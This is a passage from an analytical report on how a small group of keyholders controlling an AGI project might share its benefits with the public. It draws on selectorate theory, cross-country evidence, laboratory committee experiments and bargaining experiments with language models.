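The models above mostly treat keyholders as selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) asks what would happen if people with power cared a little about the same moral aims. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person might prefer to spend her money on herself, but would gladly contribute if everyone else did too.

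In Forethought's example, a million people each value a dollar spent on themselves 1,000 times as much as a dollar spent on a shared good. Anyone deciding alone spends everything on herself. But they would all benefit from an agreement to give one dollar each to the shared good, even if they stayed just as selfish. The good would receive a million dollars, which each person values as much as $1,000 spent on herself.

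Whether a group pays for a shared good depends on its size and on how many times more each member values a dollar of her own than a dollar spent on the shared good. If neither kind of good loses value as people get more of it, the group pays only if it has more members than this ratio. Seven keyholders who split the AGI's output equally would therefore pay only if each one's ratio were below seven. Forethought tentatively considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, so increasing the number of keys from seven to seventy would probably make no difference, though sharing control among thousands or millions of people might.

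The answer depends on people's preferences. The next table shows the share of resources that each group would spend on a shared good under four kinds of preferences, following Forethought's reasoning. The percentages are illustrative, and in each row everyone has the same preferences and an equal share of the resources.

| Preferences | One ruler | Seven who agree | 10,000 who agree | 10,000 who cannot agree |
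|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own spending worth 1,000 times as much, without limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root utilities, as in the earlier examples | 0.5% | 3.4% | 98% | almost 0% |
| A fixed 5 per cent for shared goods | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Private wants stop at 1/20,000 of all resources, with little concern for shared goods | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the first two rows, a larger ruling group would fund the shared good better, provided its members can agree. In the third row, the size of the group makes no difference. Forethought thinks this row resembles how people give today, because they rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. In the last row, a smaller group would fund the shared good better, because 10,000 people would use half of the resources on their own wants before funding anything else.

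Large groups find it difficult to agree because each person would prefer the others to pay. Forethought models a contract under which 1,000 people each pay a dollar if at least 900 of them sign. Each person values shared spending at 1 per cent of private spending, so the contract would give her benefits worth $9, yet it has only about a 33 per cent chance of going ahead. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, with a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. Seven keyholders would find it easier to agree, especially if five signatures could commit the whole project, but having so few people would limit what an agreement could achieve.

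Forethought also considers a more speculative idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. Someone who believes that very many similar decision-makers exist elsewhere in the universe might treat her own choice as evidence of theirs. Even a single ruler could then have a reason to fund shared goods, but only if she accepted this unusual way of making decisions.

Some keyholders might also be far more generous than others. Suppose one person in ten would devote an AGI mainly to helping strangers. A sole ruler picked at random would have a 10 per cent chance of being such a person, while the chance that at least five of seven randomly picked keyholders would be is less than 1 in 5,000. The same figures apply if one person in ten would use an AGI cruelly, so the five-of-seven rule makes both extremes much less likely. Keyholders from one company or social circle would probably resemble each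 other, though, which would make both extremes more likely than these figures.

A shared aim can also be narrow. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone. Such a person would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationals than with ten billion people worldwide. Keyholders from one country might similarly agree on what helps that country. Some shared aims, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, would do harm.

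### From assumptions to predictions

The table lists what each assumption would imply for the five-of-seven project. These are inferences, since none of the models describes an AGI project.

| Assumption about the keyholders | Model | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| They are selfish and might lose their privileges under a new director | Selectorate theory | The director keeps a large share, and the public gets about 1.4 per cent |
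| Their income depends on other people's work | McGuire and Olson | They provide public goods that make people more productive |
| Their income depends only on machines | McGuire and Olson's reasoning, applied to AGI | They provide what the machines need, and people benefit by accident |
| They bargain without a director | Riker | Changing groups of five divide the benefits among themselves |
| They can expel each other and nobody fills the empty seats | Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin | Five expel the other two |
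| They are selfish but sure to keep their places under a new director | Weeks | The director has to pay out nearly everything, mostly to them |
| They can detect violations and are willing to withhold approval | Svolik | The director keeps to the power-sharing agreement |
| They are secure and want some of the same results as the public | Besley and Kudamatsu | They dismiss a director who fails to deliver those results |
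| They fear a purge as much as a new director | Zeilberger | The director has to pay them more, mostly in private goods |
| They care slightly about shared moral aims and always want more for themselves | Forethought | Seven people are too few to fund those aims well |
| They care slightly about shared moral aims and have all they want for themselves | Forethought | Most resources go to those aims, even under a single ruler |

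## Evidence from countries

Political scientists have tested selectorate theory mainly on countries, which have long records of who ruled and what the public received. They have examined whether leaders with larger coalitions provide more public goods, and whether leaders with smaller ones stay in power longer. None of these tests includes a country where machines did most of the work, so the results are only indirect evidence about a group of AGI keyholders.

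### Measuring the winning coalition

Nobody can count the people whose support a dictator needs. For *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore estimated the size of the winning coalition (W) from facts that other researchers had already collected. Most of these came from Polity, a dataset that describes how countries choose their leaders. A country gets one point for each of four conditions:

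- Its regime is not military.
- Its chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- The post is open to people in general.
- Its political parties compete.

Dividing the total by four gives a score between 0 and 1. The score for the selectorate (S) is 0 if the country has no legislature, 0.5 if it has an unelected one and 1 if it has an elected one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call their own measures crude. A civilian dictatorship gets the point for not being a military regime whether its ruler depends on five people or five thousand. In a longer draft of their later critique, Clarke and Stone (2006) object that a country with all four points is just a democracy, and that its score is a poor guide to how many supporters its leader needs. Japan has had the highest possible score since the Second World War, but Gallagher and Hanson cite research describing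 its ruling coalition as narrow and mostly immune to popular pressure.

The scores for W and W/S are also almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.99. In the formal model, the director's position depends greatly on whether her five supporters come from seven fixed seats or from a pool of 10,000 possible replacements. Tests that use these scores can hardly distinguish such cases.

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduces a replacement built from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. The paper compares it with eight common indicators of regime type on how well each accounts for 30 measures of government policy. The new indicator also runs from 0 to 1 and does not count the coalition's members. Relying on expert ratings can introduce bias, because someone who thinks of a government as democratic may also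 rate its services and honesty more favorably.

### Oil, aid and political freedom

The version of the model that includes revolt predicts that rulers with small coalitions and free resources will respond to unrest by cutting the public goods that help people organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this in their 2008 article with data on 108 nations between 1972 and 1994.

They tracked five signs of unrest: antigovernment demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions. They counted a leader as facing a growing threat if a combined score for these events was higher than five years earlier. They then used W, oil exports, foreign aid, income and population to predict each country's "core public goods" five years later, adjusting for the starting level.

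The index of "core public goods" combines a rating of civil liberties, the number of radios per 1,000 people, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. It leaves out hospitals, schools and clean water.

Extra oil or aid worth 10 per cent of GDP lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation where unrest was rising and coalitions were smallest. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) It had no significant effect in the largest coalitions. The theory predicts this pattern, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found similar results when they used civil liberties alone. That check matters because the main test counts general strikes twice, both as a danger to the leader and as a sign of freedom.

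The role of unrest is less clear. Where unrest was falling, coalition size and free resources explained less of the variation, and the combined effect of oil and aid was no longer significant. But the estimated effect of oil alone in the smallest coalitions was slightly larger than where unrest was rising. Effects were also harder to detect where unrest was falling, because that group had only 509 observations, compared with 1,258 where it was rising. The data support a link between oil and restricted freedom in regimes with small coalitions, but give weaker support to the idea that unrest triggers the restrictions.

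By analogy, a director with a small coalition and plenty of income from machines might restrict information and public meetings. The test did not measure goods such as a published cure or a cheap service open to outsiders, so it gives no evidence about whether she would provide them.

### How long leaders last

In the model, an established leader's supporters are sure of their places, so she should become safer with time, above all if her coalition is small. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, tested this with a database of the dates on which leaders took and left office. They estimated the hazard rate, which is the risk that a leader who has survived until time t will lose office in the next short period:

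h(t) = p × λ × t^(p − 1)

Here λ depends on the country and the leader, and p describes how the risk changes over time (it is not the price of public goods). The risk stays constant if p is 1 and falls if p is less than 1.

The estimate of p, which describes how a leader's risk of losing office changes over time, was 0.991 for the largest coalitions and 0.548 for the smallest. After five years in office, a leader with a large coalition faced a risk only 4 per cent lower than in her first month. For a leader with a small coalition, the risk had fallen to less than a sixth of its first-month level. By the same formula, it would fall to about a twelfth of that level after twenty years.

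A small coalition gave leaders no significant protection at the start of their rule. This fits the idea that supporters need time to learn whether a new leader will keep them. If the same pattern held in an AGI project, keyholders who doubted a director would find it easiest to remove her early, before most of them felt secure under her.

Leaders with a larger selectorate also lasted longer, as the theory predicts. But the measure of selectorate size records only whether a country has a legislature and how it fills the seats. A legislature might help a dictator stay in power in other ways, such as by giving opponents a place to bargain instead of plotting.

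Free resources helped leaders with small coalitions stay in office but had no detectable effect for those with large ones. Non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP roughly halved a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office, and oil worth 10 per cent of GDP cut it by about a fifth. These estimates are uncertain, partly because the effects of oil and aid were not significant when both were included in the same test. Non-tax revenue also has a correlation of only 0.12 with oil, so the different measures of free resources may not capture the same thing.

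Economic growth also protected leaders, but only those with small coalitions. Each additional percentage point of growth lowered their risk of losing office by about 4 per cent. Even a ruler who answers to very few people may therefore have a political reason to want a growing economy. In most of these countries growth also meant more work and higher incomes for ordinary people, but AGI could allow an economy to grow without either.

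### What leaders provide over time

If a leader's hold on power becomes more secure, she can give less. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita add this to the model by letting a leader identify and replace unsuitable supporters gradually instead of all at once.

Supporters who survive a new leader's first rounds of removals could quickly become secure. Suppose half of her supporters suit her, and in each round she identifies and removes 30 per cent of those who do not. A supporter's chance of losing his place is 15 per cent in the first round. If he is still there, it falls to about 4 per cent in the sixth round and less than 1 per cent in the eleventh.

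Melnick and colleagues tested the prediction on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They compared each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as geography. They measured public goods by how equally political groups could access public services, and private goods by public-sector corruption. The next table gives the effect sizes in standard deviations.

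| Outcome | Coalition score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from first to tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | up about 1 | down 0.13 |
| Public goods | up about 0.4 | down about 0.1 |
| Private goods as a share of public and private goods | down about 0.25 | up about 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | up 1.2 | down about 0.2 |

Coalition size mattered about 2.5 to 8 times as much as time in office. If the same were true of an AGI project, limiting the director's term would help, but changing whom she has to satisfy would help much more. However, a rise in coalition size from 0.4 to 0.8 is very large. It would move a country from about the 25th percentile to the 70th, which usually means a new kind of regime, a much bigger change than adding a few seats to a committee.

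The results also depend on how one measures public goods. A government that gave everyone equally bad services would do well on the main measure. When Melnick and colleagues used spending on health, education and defence instead, the effects of time in office were in the same direction but not statistically significant. They also ran a stricter test that compared each leader only with his own earlier years. Freedom of assembly still fell and torture still rose, but the other effects lost significance. This may be because the average leader stays in office for only about four years, which leaves few years to compare.

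Freedom of assembly is also a questionable test of the effects of coalition size. A leader who has to win competitive elections can hardly ban her opponents from meeting, so this freedom may be part of what makes the coalition large.

### Coalition size or democracy?

This overlap between large coalitions and democracy affects nearly all the country evidence. Democracies also tend to have a free press and independent courts and to tolerate opposition, and any of these might improve people's lives. To show that W itself matters, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues needed to compare countries with different values of W that were otherwise equally democratic.

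Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, show that the tests in the 2003 book did not make this comparison. A standard regression that includes both W and a democracy score attributes the variation they share to neither, because there is no way to tell which one is responsible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, and put only the part they could not predict into the main regression. That part is uncorrelated with W, so their method attributed to W everything the two had in common. The estimated effect of W was exactly the same as if they had left democracy out. They treated national income the same way.

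Clarke and Stone work through the example of national savings. In the book, moving from the lowest to the highest value of W appeared to raise savings by 12.64 percentage points. The error in that figure has two parts:

(1.01 × −7.74) + (3.69 × 6.24) ≈ 15.22

The numbers 1.01 and 3.69 measure how much democracy and the logarithm of income rise with W, and −7.74 and 6.24 measure the effects of those two variables on savings. Subtracting 15.22 from 12.64 leaves −2.58, which is not statistically different from zero.

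The next table shows what happened to this and four other results. Each figure is the estimated effect of moving from the lowest W to the highest.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, percentage points | +12.6 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Government spending, percentage points of GDP | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | +5.9 | +1.2 |
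| Illiteracy, percentage points | −36 | −13 |
| Life expectancy, years | +13.5 | +2.7 |

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results. Twenty-eight were no longer statistically significant, and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70.

In the 2006 draft, Clarke and Stone report that seven of ten public health measures and three of four education measures kept a significant link with W, though usually a weaker one. The link with economic growth disappeared, as did the significant links with all three measures of private benefits (black markets, construction and corruption).

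The failure on private benefits is a problem for applying the theory to keyholders, because private payments to supporters are supposed to distinguish small coalitions from large ones. But it is not strong evidence against the theory. The corrected estimates for black markets and construction kept their direction and about three quarters of their size but became much less precise, while the effect for corruption almost disappeared. All three measures are also indirect, because governments have good reason to hide private payments.

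Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. It supported the theory in only two of 32 tests. Ten tests gave significant results against the theory, 17 were inconclusive, and three had too little data. But this measure covers just 20 countries, all democracies, where even the smallest governing coalition represents a great many voters, so it can hardly show what happens when a leader needs only a handful of people.

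Controlling for democracy is also open to question. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued that a country's level of democracy partly results from W. If they are right, comparing only equally democratic countries hides some of W's effect. But they also claimed in the book that W had effects independent of democracy, and a method that in effect ignores democracy cannot support that claim.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests with a different one, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. They found that W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

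Neither side now defends the original method, but they still disagree about whether W has effects separate from those of democracy as a whole. The retest cannot fully settle this because its measure of W has the same weaknesses as before. Gallagher and Hanson remain sceptical for that reason. They also cite work in which Hanson found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition already capture.

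It seems safe to conclude that countries with broad, competitive politics tend to provide more public goods, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to coalition size. This matters for an AGI project because adding keyholders would enlarge the coalition without bringing a free press, independent courts or rival parties. If those institutions produce most of the benefit, adding keyholders would achieve much less than the comparison between dictatorships and democracies suggests.

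### China and its neighbours

Individual countries can show how a mechanism works in ways that averages cannot. Gallagher and Hanson chose East Asia because several of its narrow regimes did what selectorate theory predicts only for broad ones. On the 2003 measures, China, Vietnam and North Korea had the same scores for winning coalition size (W) and selectorate size (S) for nearly the whole period. Yet China and Vietnam grew rapidly and greatly reduced poverty, while North Korea stayed poor. In China, the same party presided over both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the boom that followed the 1978 reforms.

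Gallagher and Hanson attribute the change in China to who belonged to the coalition. Deng Xiaoping, who led the reforms, sent dozens of party officials to see how far neighbours such as Singapore and South Korea had pulled ahead economically. Reformers gave more influence to provincial leaders who stood to gain from markets. The party came to judge local officials mainly by economic growth and foreign investment, so attracting a factory could help an official's career. The group at the top hardly changed in size. The party's Politburo Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine in 2002, about the size of the hypothetical group of keyholders.

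Vietnam's reformers divided provinces in a way that gave supporters of market reform a larger share of the party's Central Committee. The committee grew as a result, but Gallagher and Hanson argue that its new balance of opinion mattered more than its size.

The Chinese government also combined generosity with repression. State firms laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001. When workers protested, officials often paid them overdue wages and pensions while arresting the organisers, and the state expanded unemployment insurance and income support. The 2008 model cannot describe this policy because it treats freedoms and services alike.

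Selectorate theory partly explains why some rulers make their people more productive. Rulers who tax people's work gain when that work produces more, and the study of leader survival found that growth helps keep such rulers in office. But North Korea's leaders had the same incentives, so something else must explain why only some rulers acted on them. Gallagher and Hanson point to what coalition members wanted and to institutions that could carry it out.

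After the Second World War, South Korea and Taiwan had few natural resources and faced communist rivals that claimed their territory. Their rulers could not rely on oil revenue, so they needed productive workers. They also had good reason to fear an uprising or an invasion, so they needed a population that saw some benefit in the regime. Keyholders with a capable AGI might not need workers for revenue or popular support for security.

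Gallagher and Hanson cite research that found both the best and the worst economic performance among authoritarian states, so East Asia's successes are not typical of narrow regimes. A small group of keyholders might likewise be much better or much worse for the public than the average for such regimes suggests, depending on what its members want.

An AGI project could copy part of China's approach by linking keyholders' pay or reappointment to results that reach the public, such as the number of people with access to a new treatment. But Chinese local officials had superiors who checked their results and could promote them. Keyholders at the top of a project would need an outside body to do the same.

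### Oil money in the Gulf and Norway

The Gulf monarchies also provide more public services than their narrow coalitions would suggest. Ruling families hold most of the power in countries such as Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, yet citizens receive free or heavily subsidised schooling and health care. This does not contradict the 2008 test, which dealt mainly with political freedom, since the same governments restrict political parties and the press.

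Some of this generosity is closer to a club good than a public good. Citizens receive benefits that foreign residents do not, and secure government jobs go mainly to citizens. A ruler who can withdraw such benefits can use them to reward loyalty across a much larger group than her inner circle.

The Gulf states are also roughly comparable to an economy run by machines, because in several of them foreigners do most of the work and have no say in politics. Rulers there already support many citizens whose labour they don't need, which is some reason for hope about life after AGI. But those citizens still hold posts in the army, the police and the ministries, and they could cause serious trouble if they lost their benefits. Drago and Laine warn, in the case of Oman, that rulers might end such spending once machines could prevent a revolt.

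Norway had a broad coalition before it had oil. All men and women had the vote by 1913, and companies found the first major offshore field in 1969. When the oil money arrived, leaders already needed the support of a large part of the population, and they later put much of that money into a public fund. This fits the finding that oil has no significant effect on public goods where coalitions are large.

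Norway also had the advantages of a competent civil service and an economy that was prosperous without oil. Most government revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so the government benefits greatly from educated, healthy workers. Norway's case supports the argument for settling who controls an AGI before it becomes valuable, but it does not show that voters could keep control of a resource that made their own work unnecessary.

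### Purges in Iraq and Cuba

Saddam Hussein's purge of July 1979 illustrates how a leader can reshape a coalition after taking power. In the basic model, a new leader learns whom to replace only once in office. Saddam acted within a week, but he probably already knew whom to replace because he had been the second most powerful man in the regime for years.

Fidel Castro took longer. According to Melnick and colleagues, two of the 21 ministers in his original 1959 cabinet were gone by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Several of his closest associates from the revolution were executed soon after his victory.

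These examples fit the theory, but they cannot show how often new leaders behave this way, because writers pick dramatic cases. A purge can also have other causes, such as ideology or a real plot against the leader.

The meeting where Saddam announced his purge illustrates a coordination problem that national averages don't show. The officials in the hall might have been able to resist together, but anyone who stood up alone risked being added to the list of the accused. Keyholders would face a similar problem if a director could remove them one at a time, even if most of them privately opposed her. Requiring several other keyholders to approve each removal would make it harder to isolate anyone, provided the director could not frighten them into approving it.

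### States that still needed people

Every government in these studies, even one with a W score of 0, depended on thousands of soldiers, officials and workers who could desert, strike or ignore orders. A director who needed five signatures and no other help would have a smaller coalition than any government in the data, so the tests cannot show how she would behave.

The evidence on leader survival probably applies best to control of AGI, because it concerns trust between a leader and her supporters. That relationship could exist among seven keyholders even if machines did all the other work, as long as the keyholders could still remove the director.

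The oil results apply to AGI in direction but not in size. Extrapolating the estimate for the smallest coalitions linearly to an economy whose entire output came from AGI would give a fall of two standard deviations in core public goods. But no country gets all its output from oil, and the relationship may not stay linear that far. The loss could be smaller if AGI made many goods cheap to share, or larger if the last few workers and soldiers it replaced had been restraining the ruler.

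Lessons from the success of some East Asian autocracies apply least well to AGI keyholders. The rulers of those autocracies shared the gains from growth with people whose work produced it and whose anger could threaten the regime. Keyholders who didn't need the public might still share out of conviction, or because they wanted the same things as everyone else, but the cases of China and Taiwan can't show whether they would, since the rulers of both needed the public.

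The country data also provide little evidence about a project inside a functioning democracy. Seven keyholders in such a country would still have to obey its courts and pay its taxes, and elected politicians could change the laws that govern them. The government's large coalition might protect the public better than any change in the number of keys, but only while the state could enforce its decisions against the keyholders.

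## Laboratory experiments with committees

With country data, researchers can hardly separate the effect of coalition size from the other effects of democracy. In a laboratory, they can change the number of votes a proposal needs and keep everything else the same. The groups are also about the size of the hypothetical board of seven keyholders. But the participants divide small sums of money, and the experiments rarely include anyone without a vote.

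### One, three or five votes

Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*, compared committees of five that needed one, three or five votes to pass a budget. The figures below come from the working-paper version. (The journal also published an erratum to *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*.)

In each round, a committee has 20 units to divide between private payments to its members and a public good that lasts from round to round. A stock of y units of the public good earns every member 2√y per round. The committee can take units back out of the stock and hand them out. A randomly chosen member proposes a budget. If the budget fails to pass, the committee invests nothing and each member gets 4 units.

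A selfish proposer who needs q votes has to satisfy q people, including herself. Once the stock is large enough that she has to pay for votes, she counts what the public good is worth to those q people and ignores the others. Battaglini and colleagues show that the stock should then settle at

y = (n/(n/q − d))²

where n is the number of members and d is the discount factor, 0.75 in the experiment. For five members, this gives about 1.4 units if one vote is enough, 30 if three are needed and 400 if all five are. The best stock for the five members as a group is also 400.

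By the same formula, a committee of seven would settle at 15 per cent of its best stock if it needed five votes, 36 per cent with six, and 100 per cent with all seven, so most of the increase comes from requiring the last two votes. The calculation assumes that members take random turns proposing, so it does not apply to a project with a permanent director.

Ninety students at the California Institute of Technology took part, 30 under each rule, and changed groups between games. After each round, a die roll gave the game a three in four chance of continuing. This gave the students a reason to discount the future, as the theory assumes.

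| Votes needed | Predicted final stock | Predicted stock after 10 rounds | Median stock after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 of 5 | 400 | 72 | 63 |

Committees that needed more votes built more of the public good, and those that needed three votes built almost exactly the amount the theory predicted. A committee that invested everything would have had 200 units after ten rounds, but the typical committee fell far short of that even under unanimity. The theory predicts slow progress under unanimity because proposers divert some of the money to private payments.

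The path to these levels matched the theory less closely. Committees under all three rules invested much more than predicted in the first two rounds. Those needing one or three votes later withdrew some of this investment, while unanimous committees mostly stopped adding to it.

The figures for the tenth round come from few committees, because a game had only about a 1 in 13 chance of lasting that long. Unanimous committees had significantly more of the public good than one-vote committees in every round. The differences between majority rule and the other two rules were significant only in the first six rounds.

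The one-vote rule also differs from permanent rule because it gives all the power to a new, randomly chosen member each round, so anyone who invests may see the next dictator take the money. One group invested everything for four rounds, built up 80 units and lost it all in the fifth. For a permanent, selfish ruler, like Olson's stationary bandit, the formula (with n and q both equal to 1) gives 16 units instead of 1.4. Much of the predicted gap between one vote and three therefore comes from the rotation of power, and a director with a secure job might look after shared equipment better than these dictators did.

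Requiring more votes can delay agreement. Committees passed 84 per cent of proposals under majority rule and 69 per cent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg found in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that each person was more likely to reject an offer under unanimity, which led to more costly delay. In an AGI project, the effect of a deadlock would depend on the task. Delay could lead to deaths if the keyholders were arguing over a cure, but it could prevent an accident if the task was dangerous.

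Stricter voting rules also helped in an experiment on borrowing. In *The Political Economy of Public Debt*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) let committees borrow in the first of two periods. Committees that needed more votes to pass a proposal invested more in public goods and borrowed less.

### How much the public good is worth

In *Pork versus public goods*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2010) tested a model in which a legislature bargains over public goods and "pork", meaning payments to particular members' districts. They looked at what happens as the public good becomes more valuable relative to pork.

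When the theory predicted only public goods, groups provided almost no private goods. When it predicted only private goods, most of the proposals that passed shared the money among just enough members to win the vote. These results support the earlier argument about AGI and cheap public goods. Even a small, selfish group will choose a public good if its members get enough from it.

Between these extremes, the theory predicts a mixture, and proposers did take some private goods for themselves and put the rest of the budget into public goods. But Fréchette and colleagues found that groups in this middle range provided less of the public good as it became more valuable, which contradicts the theory. They attribute this to proposers having much less power than predicted. The models of AGI keyholders may be more reliable about extreme cases, such as a cure that costs nothing to publish, than about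 the exact percentages in between.

### Leaders who can lose their jobs

Nobody has to win re-election in the committee experiments, so they cannot test the loyalty norm. Andrew Bausch's experiments are closer to selectorate theory. *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2014) reports the first, which compared "democratic" with "autocratic" groups. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, appears to describe the same experiment. A democratic leader needed the votes of a majority, while an autocratic leader needed only one supporter besides herself.

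The results went in the direction the theory predicts. Democratic leaders invested more in public goods, and their citizens earned more on average. Autocratic leaders earned more than democratic ones. Because the experimenter set the rule, differences in national history or wealth cannot explain these results, though they might explain the pattern in the country data.

Bausch also had the groups compete in simulated wars. His model predicts that citizens will reveal what they know about their own skills if they expect a share of the winnings. He found some evidence that democratic groups organised themselves more efficiently, but they did not win more often. An AGI project with a small coalition might similarly miss flaws, because engineers who expect to gain nothing from its success have less reason to report ones that only they have noticed.

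The second experiment, *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2015), examined how leaders treat supporters over time. Leaders first competed with other groups, then divided the winnings within their own group and stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed small ones were more likely to pay particular citizens.

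People who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not. Supporters of a large-coalition leader got no such advantage. This fits part of the loyalty norm, since it gives supporters of a small-coalition leader a reason to stay with her. These payments don't measure the other part, which is whether supporters would turn down a better immediate offer from a challenger because they feared exclusion later.

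Small-coalition leaders also earned more as the game went on, and Bausch suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. The director of an AGI project might likewise begin by pleasing all seven keyholders and later drop the two whose approval she doesn't need.

### Goods for the committee and goods for everyone

The main limitation of the committee experiments is that their "public" good benefits only committee members. In the theory behind the experiment with one, three or five votes, each member represents one of five districts that together make up the country, so a rule that all five must agree gives every citizen a representative. The same rule would leave most citizens unrepresented if the members were keyholders who represented only themselves.

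For seven keyholders, a shared good might be a private clinic or a bunker. A published cure would also be a shared good, but it would reach everyone else too. Requiring more approvals makes it harder to leave a keyholder out, so it favours goods that all seven enjoy. But it gives them no new reason to prefer the published cure to the private clinic, and it could even harm outsiders, for example if the shared good were a surveillance system that protected the keyholders from protests.

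Suppose five people outside the five-person committee benefited from its public good as much as the members did. Under the formula for that committee, the best stock for all ten people would be 1,600 units, but a selfish committee would still stop at 400, even under unanimity. With 95 outsiders, the best stock would be 160,000 units, and 400 would be only 0.25 per cent of that. The outsiders would benefit from even those 400 units only if the committee could not exclude them.

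Bausch's experiments are a somewhat better guide to how outsiders would fare, because a group's public goods also benefit citizens who did not support the leader. But those citizens have a say in choosing the leader, so she may need their support later, whereas most people affected by an AGI would have no say over its director.

One classroom game includes people without a vote. In ABLConnect's *Participant Instructions*, from a Harvard collection of teaching exercises, a leader can either spend 40 points on a public good that gives 5 points to everyone, including non-voters, or divide the points equally among the voters. With seven voters, each would get about 5.7 points from the division, so selfish voters would prefer it to the public good. With nine voters, each would get about 4.4, so they would prefer the public good. The number of non-voters doesn't affect this choice.

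Researchers could adapt this game to test directly whether adding keyholders to an AGI project would benefit the public. They could vary the number of votes a leader needs while keeping the number of outsiders fixed, and let the leader choose between spending on a good for everyone and a good for voters only. If requiring more votes mainly increased spending on the voters' own good, adding keyholders would look much less useful to the public.

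### Students, small sums and fairness

The students in the committee experiment earned about $20 to $50 for one or two hours. Control of an AGI could be worth billions of dollars and could bring power that money cannot buy. People who give up a few dollars to be fair might not give up a fortune. But keyholders might already be rich, or might care about their reputations more than students who make decisions through a computer do.

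The students were often generous at first. Under the one-vote rule, a selfish dictator should have invested 1.4 units in the first round, but the median investment was 18.8 out of 20. This generosity did not last, so the early behaviour of keyholders might be a poor guide to what they would do after several years.

Voters also punished greed to some extent. Under majority rule, they were less likely to accept a budget that gave the proposer a large private payment, even after Battaglini and colleagues allowed for the voters' own gains. Committees that required unanimity divided private payments almost equally, with 23 per cent going to the proposer and 19 per cent to the member who got least. Under majority rule, the proposer and two others received 80 per cent of these payments.

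Fairness inside a committee may not help anyone outside it. *Greasing the Wheels* (2015) examines groups that pay for pork and public goods from the same budget, so that spending more on the public good makes members' payoffs more equal. It found that members' dislike of inequality generally reduced inequality within the coalition by limiting what the proposer could take, but did not always increase spending on the public good, because different kinds of proposals then passed. Fair-minded keyholders might similarly insist on equal shares for one another and leave the public's share unchanged.

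Equal shares don't necessarily come from a concern for fairness, either. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) links them to the difficulty of the bargaining problem. It also describes earlier three-person experiments in which proposers tended to leave out the person who would receive most if talks failed, presumably because that person's vote would have required a larger share. For the same reason, the two keyholders the director leaves out might include one who is independently wealthy and could easily refuse her offers.

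Keyholders would also know each other much longer than the students did. In theory, patient members can keep a committee at its best level of investment by punishing anyone who takes too much. No student committee managed this for long. The most successful one under majority rule invested everything for seven rounds, reached 140 units and then stopped. Keyholders who worked together for years might do better, although the benefits could still stay within the group.

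### Language models as committee members

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) varied the number of votes needed to adopt a plan. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. In each of the 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, exactly one available plan left all three groups better off than if they failed to agree.

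Ali ran each of these games twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each made one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the weakest group, but usually by preventing any agreement.

Another experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, suggests why. One of three representatives proposed a plan, and all three had to approve it. In one game, a failed vote would have left the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would have raised these scores to 51, 58 and 60. The first instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it.

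In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Such a plan passed in six games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which is no better than picking plans at random, since half of them benefited everyone.

In the hypothetical AGI project, keyholders could similarly block a director's bad proposals without getting to vote on a good one. Letting keyholders make their own proposals might help them, but it would help outsiders only if some keyholder wanted to speak for them.

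Two other simulations include voting, but neither compares leaders who need few votes with leaders who need many. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), language models elected managers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), two of three simulated workers kept electing each other, while the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

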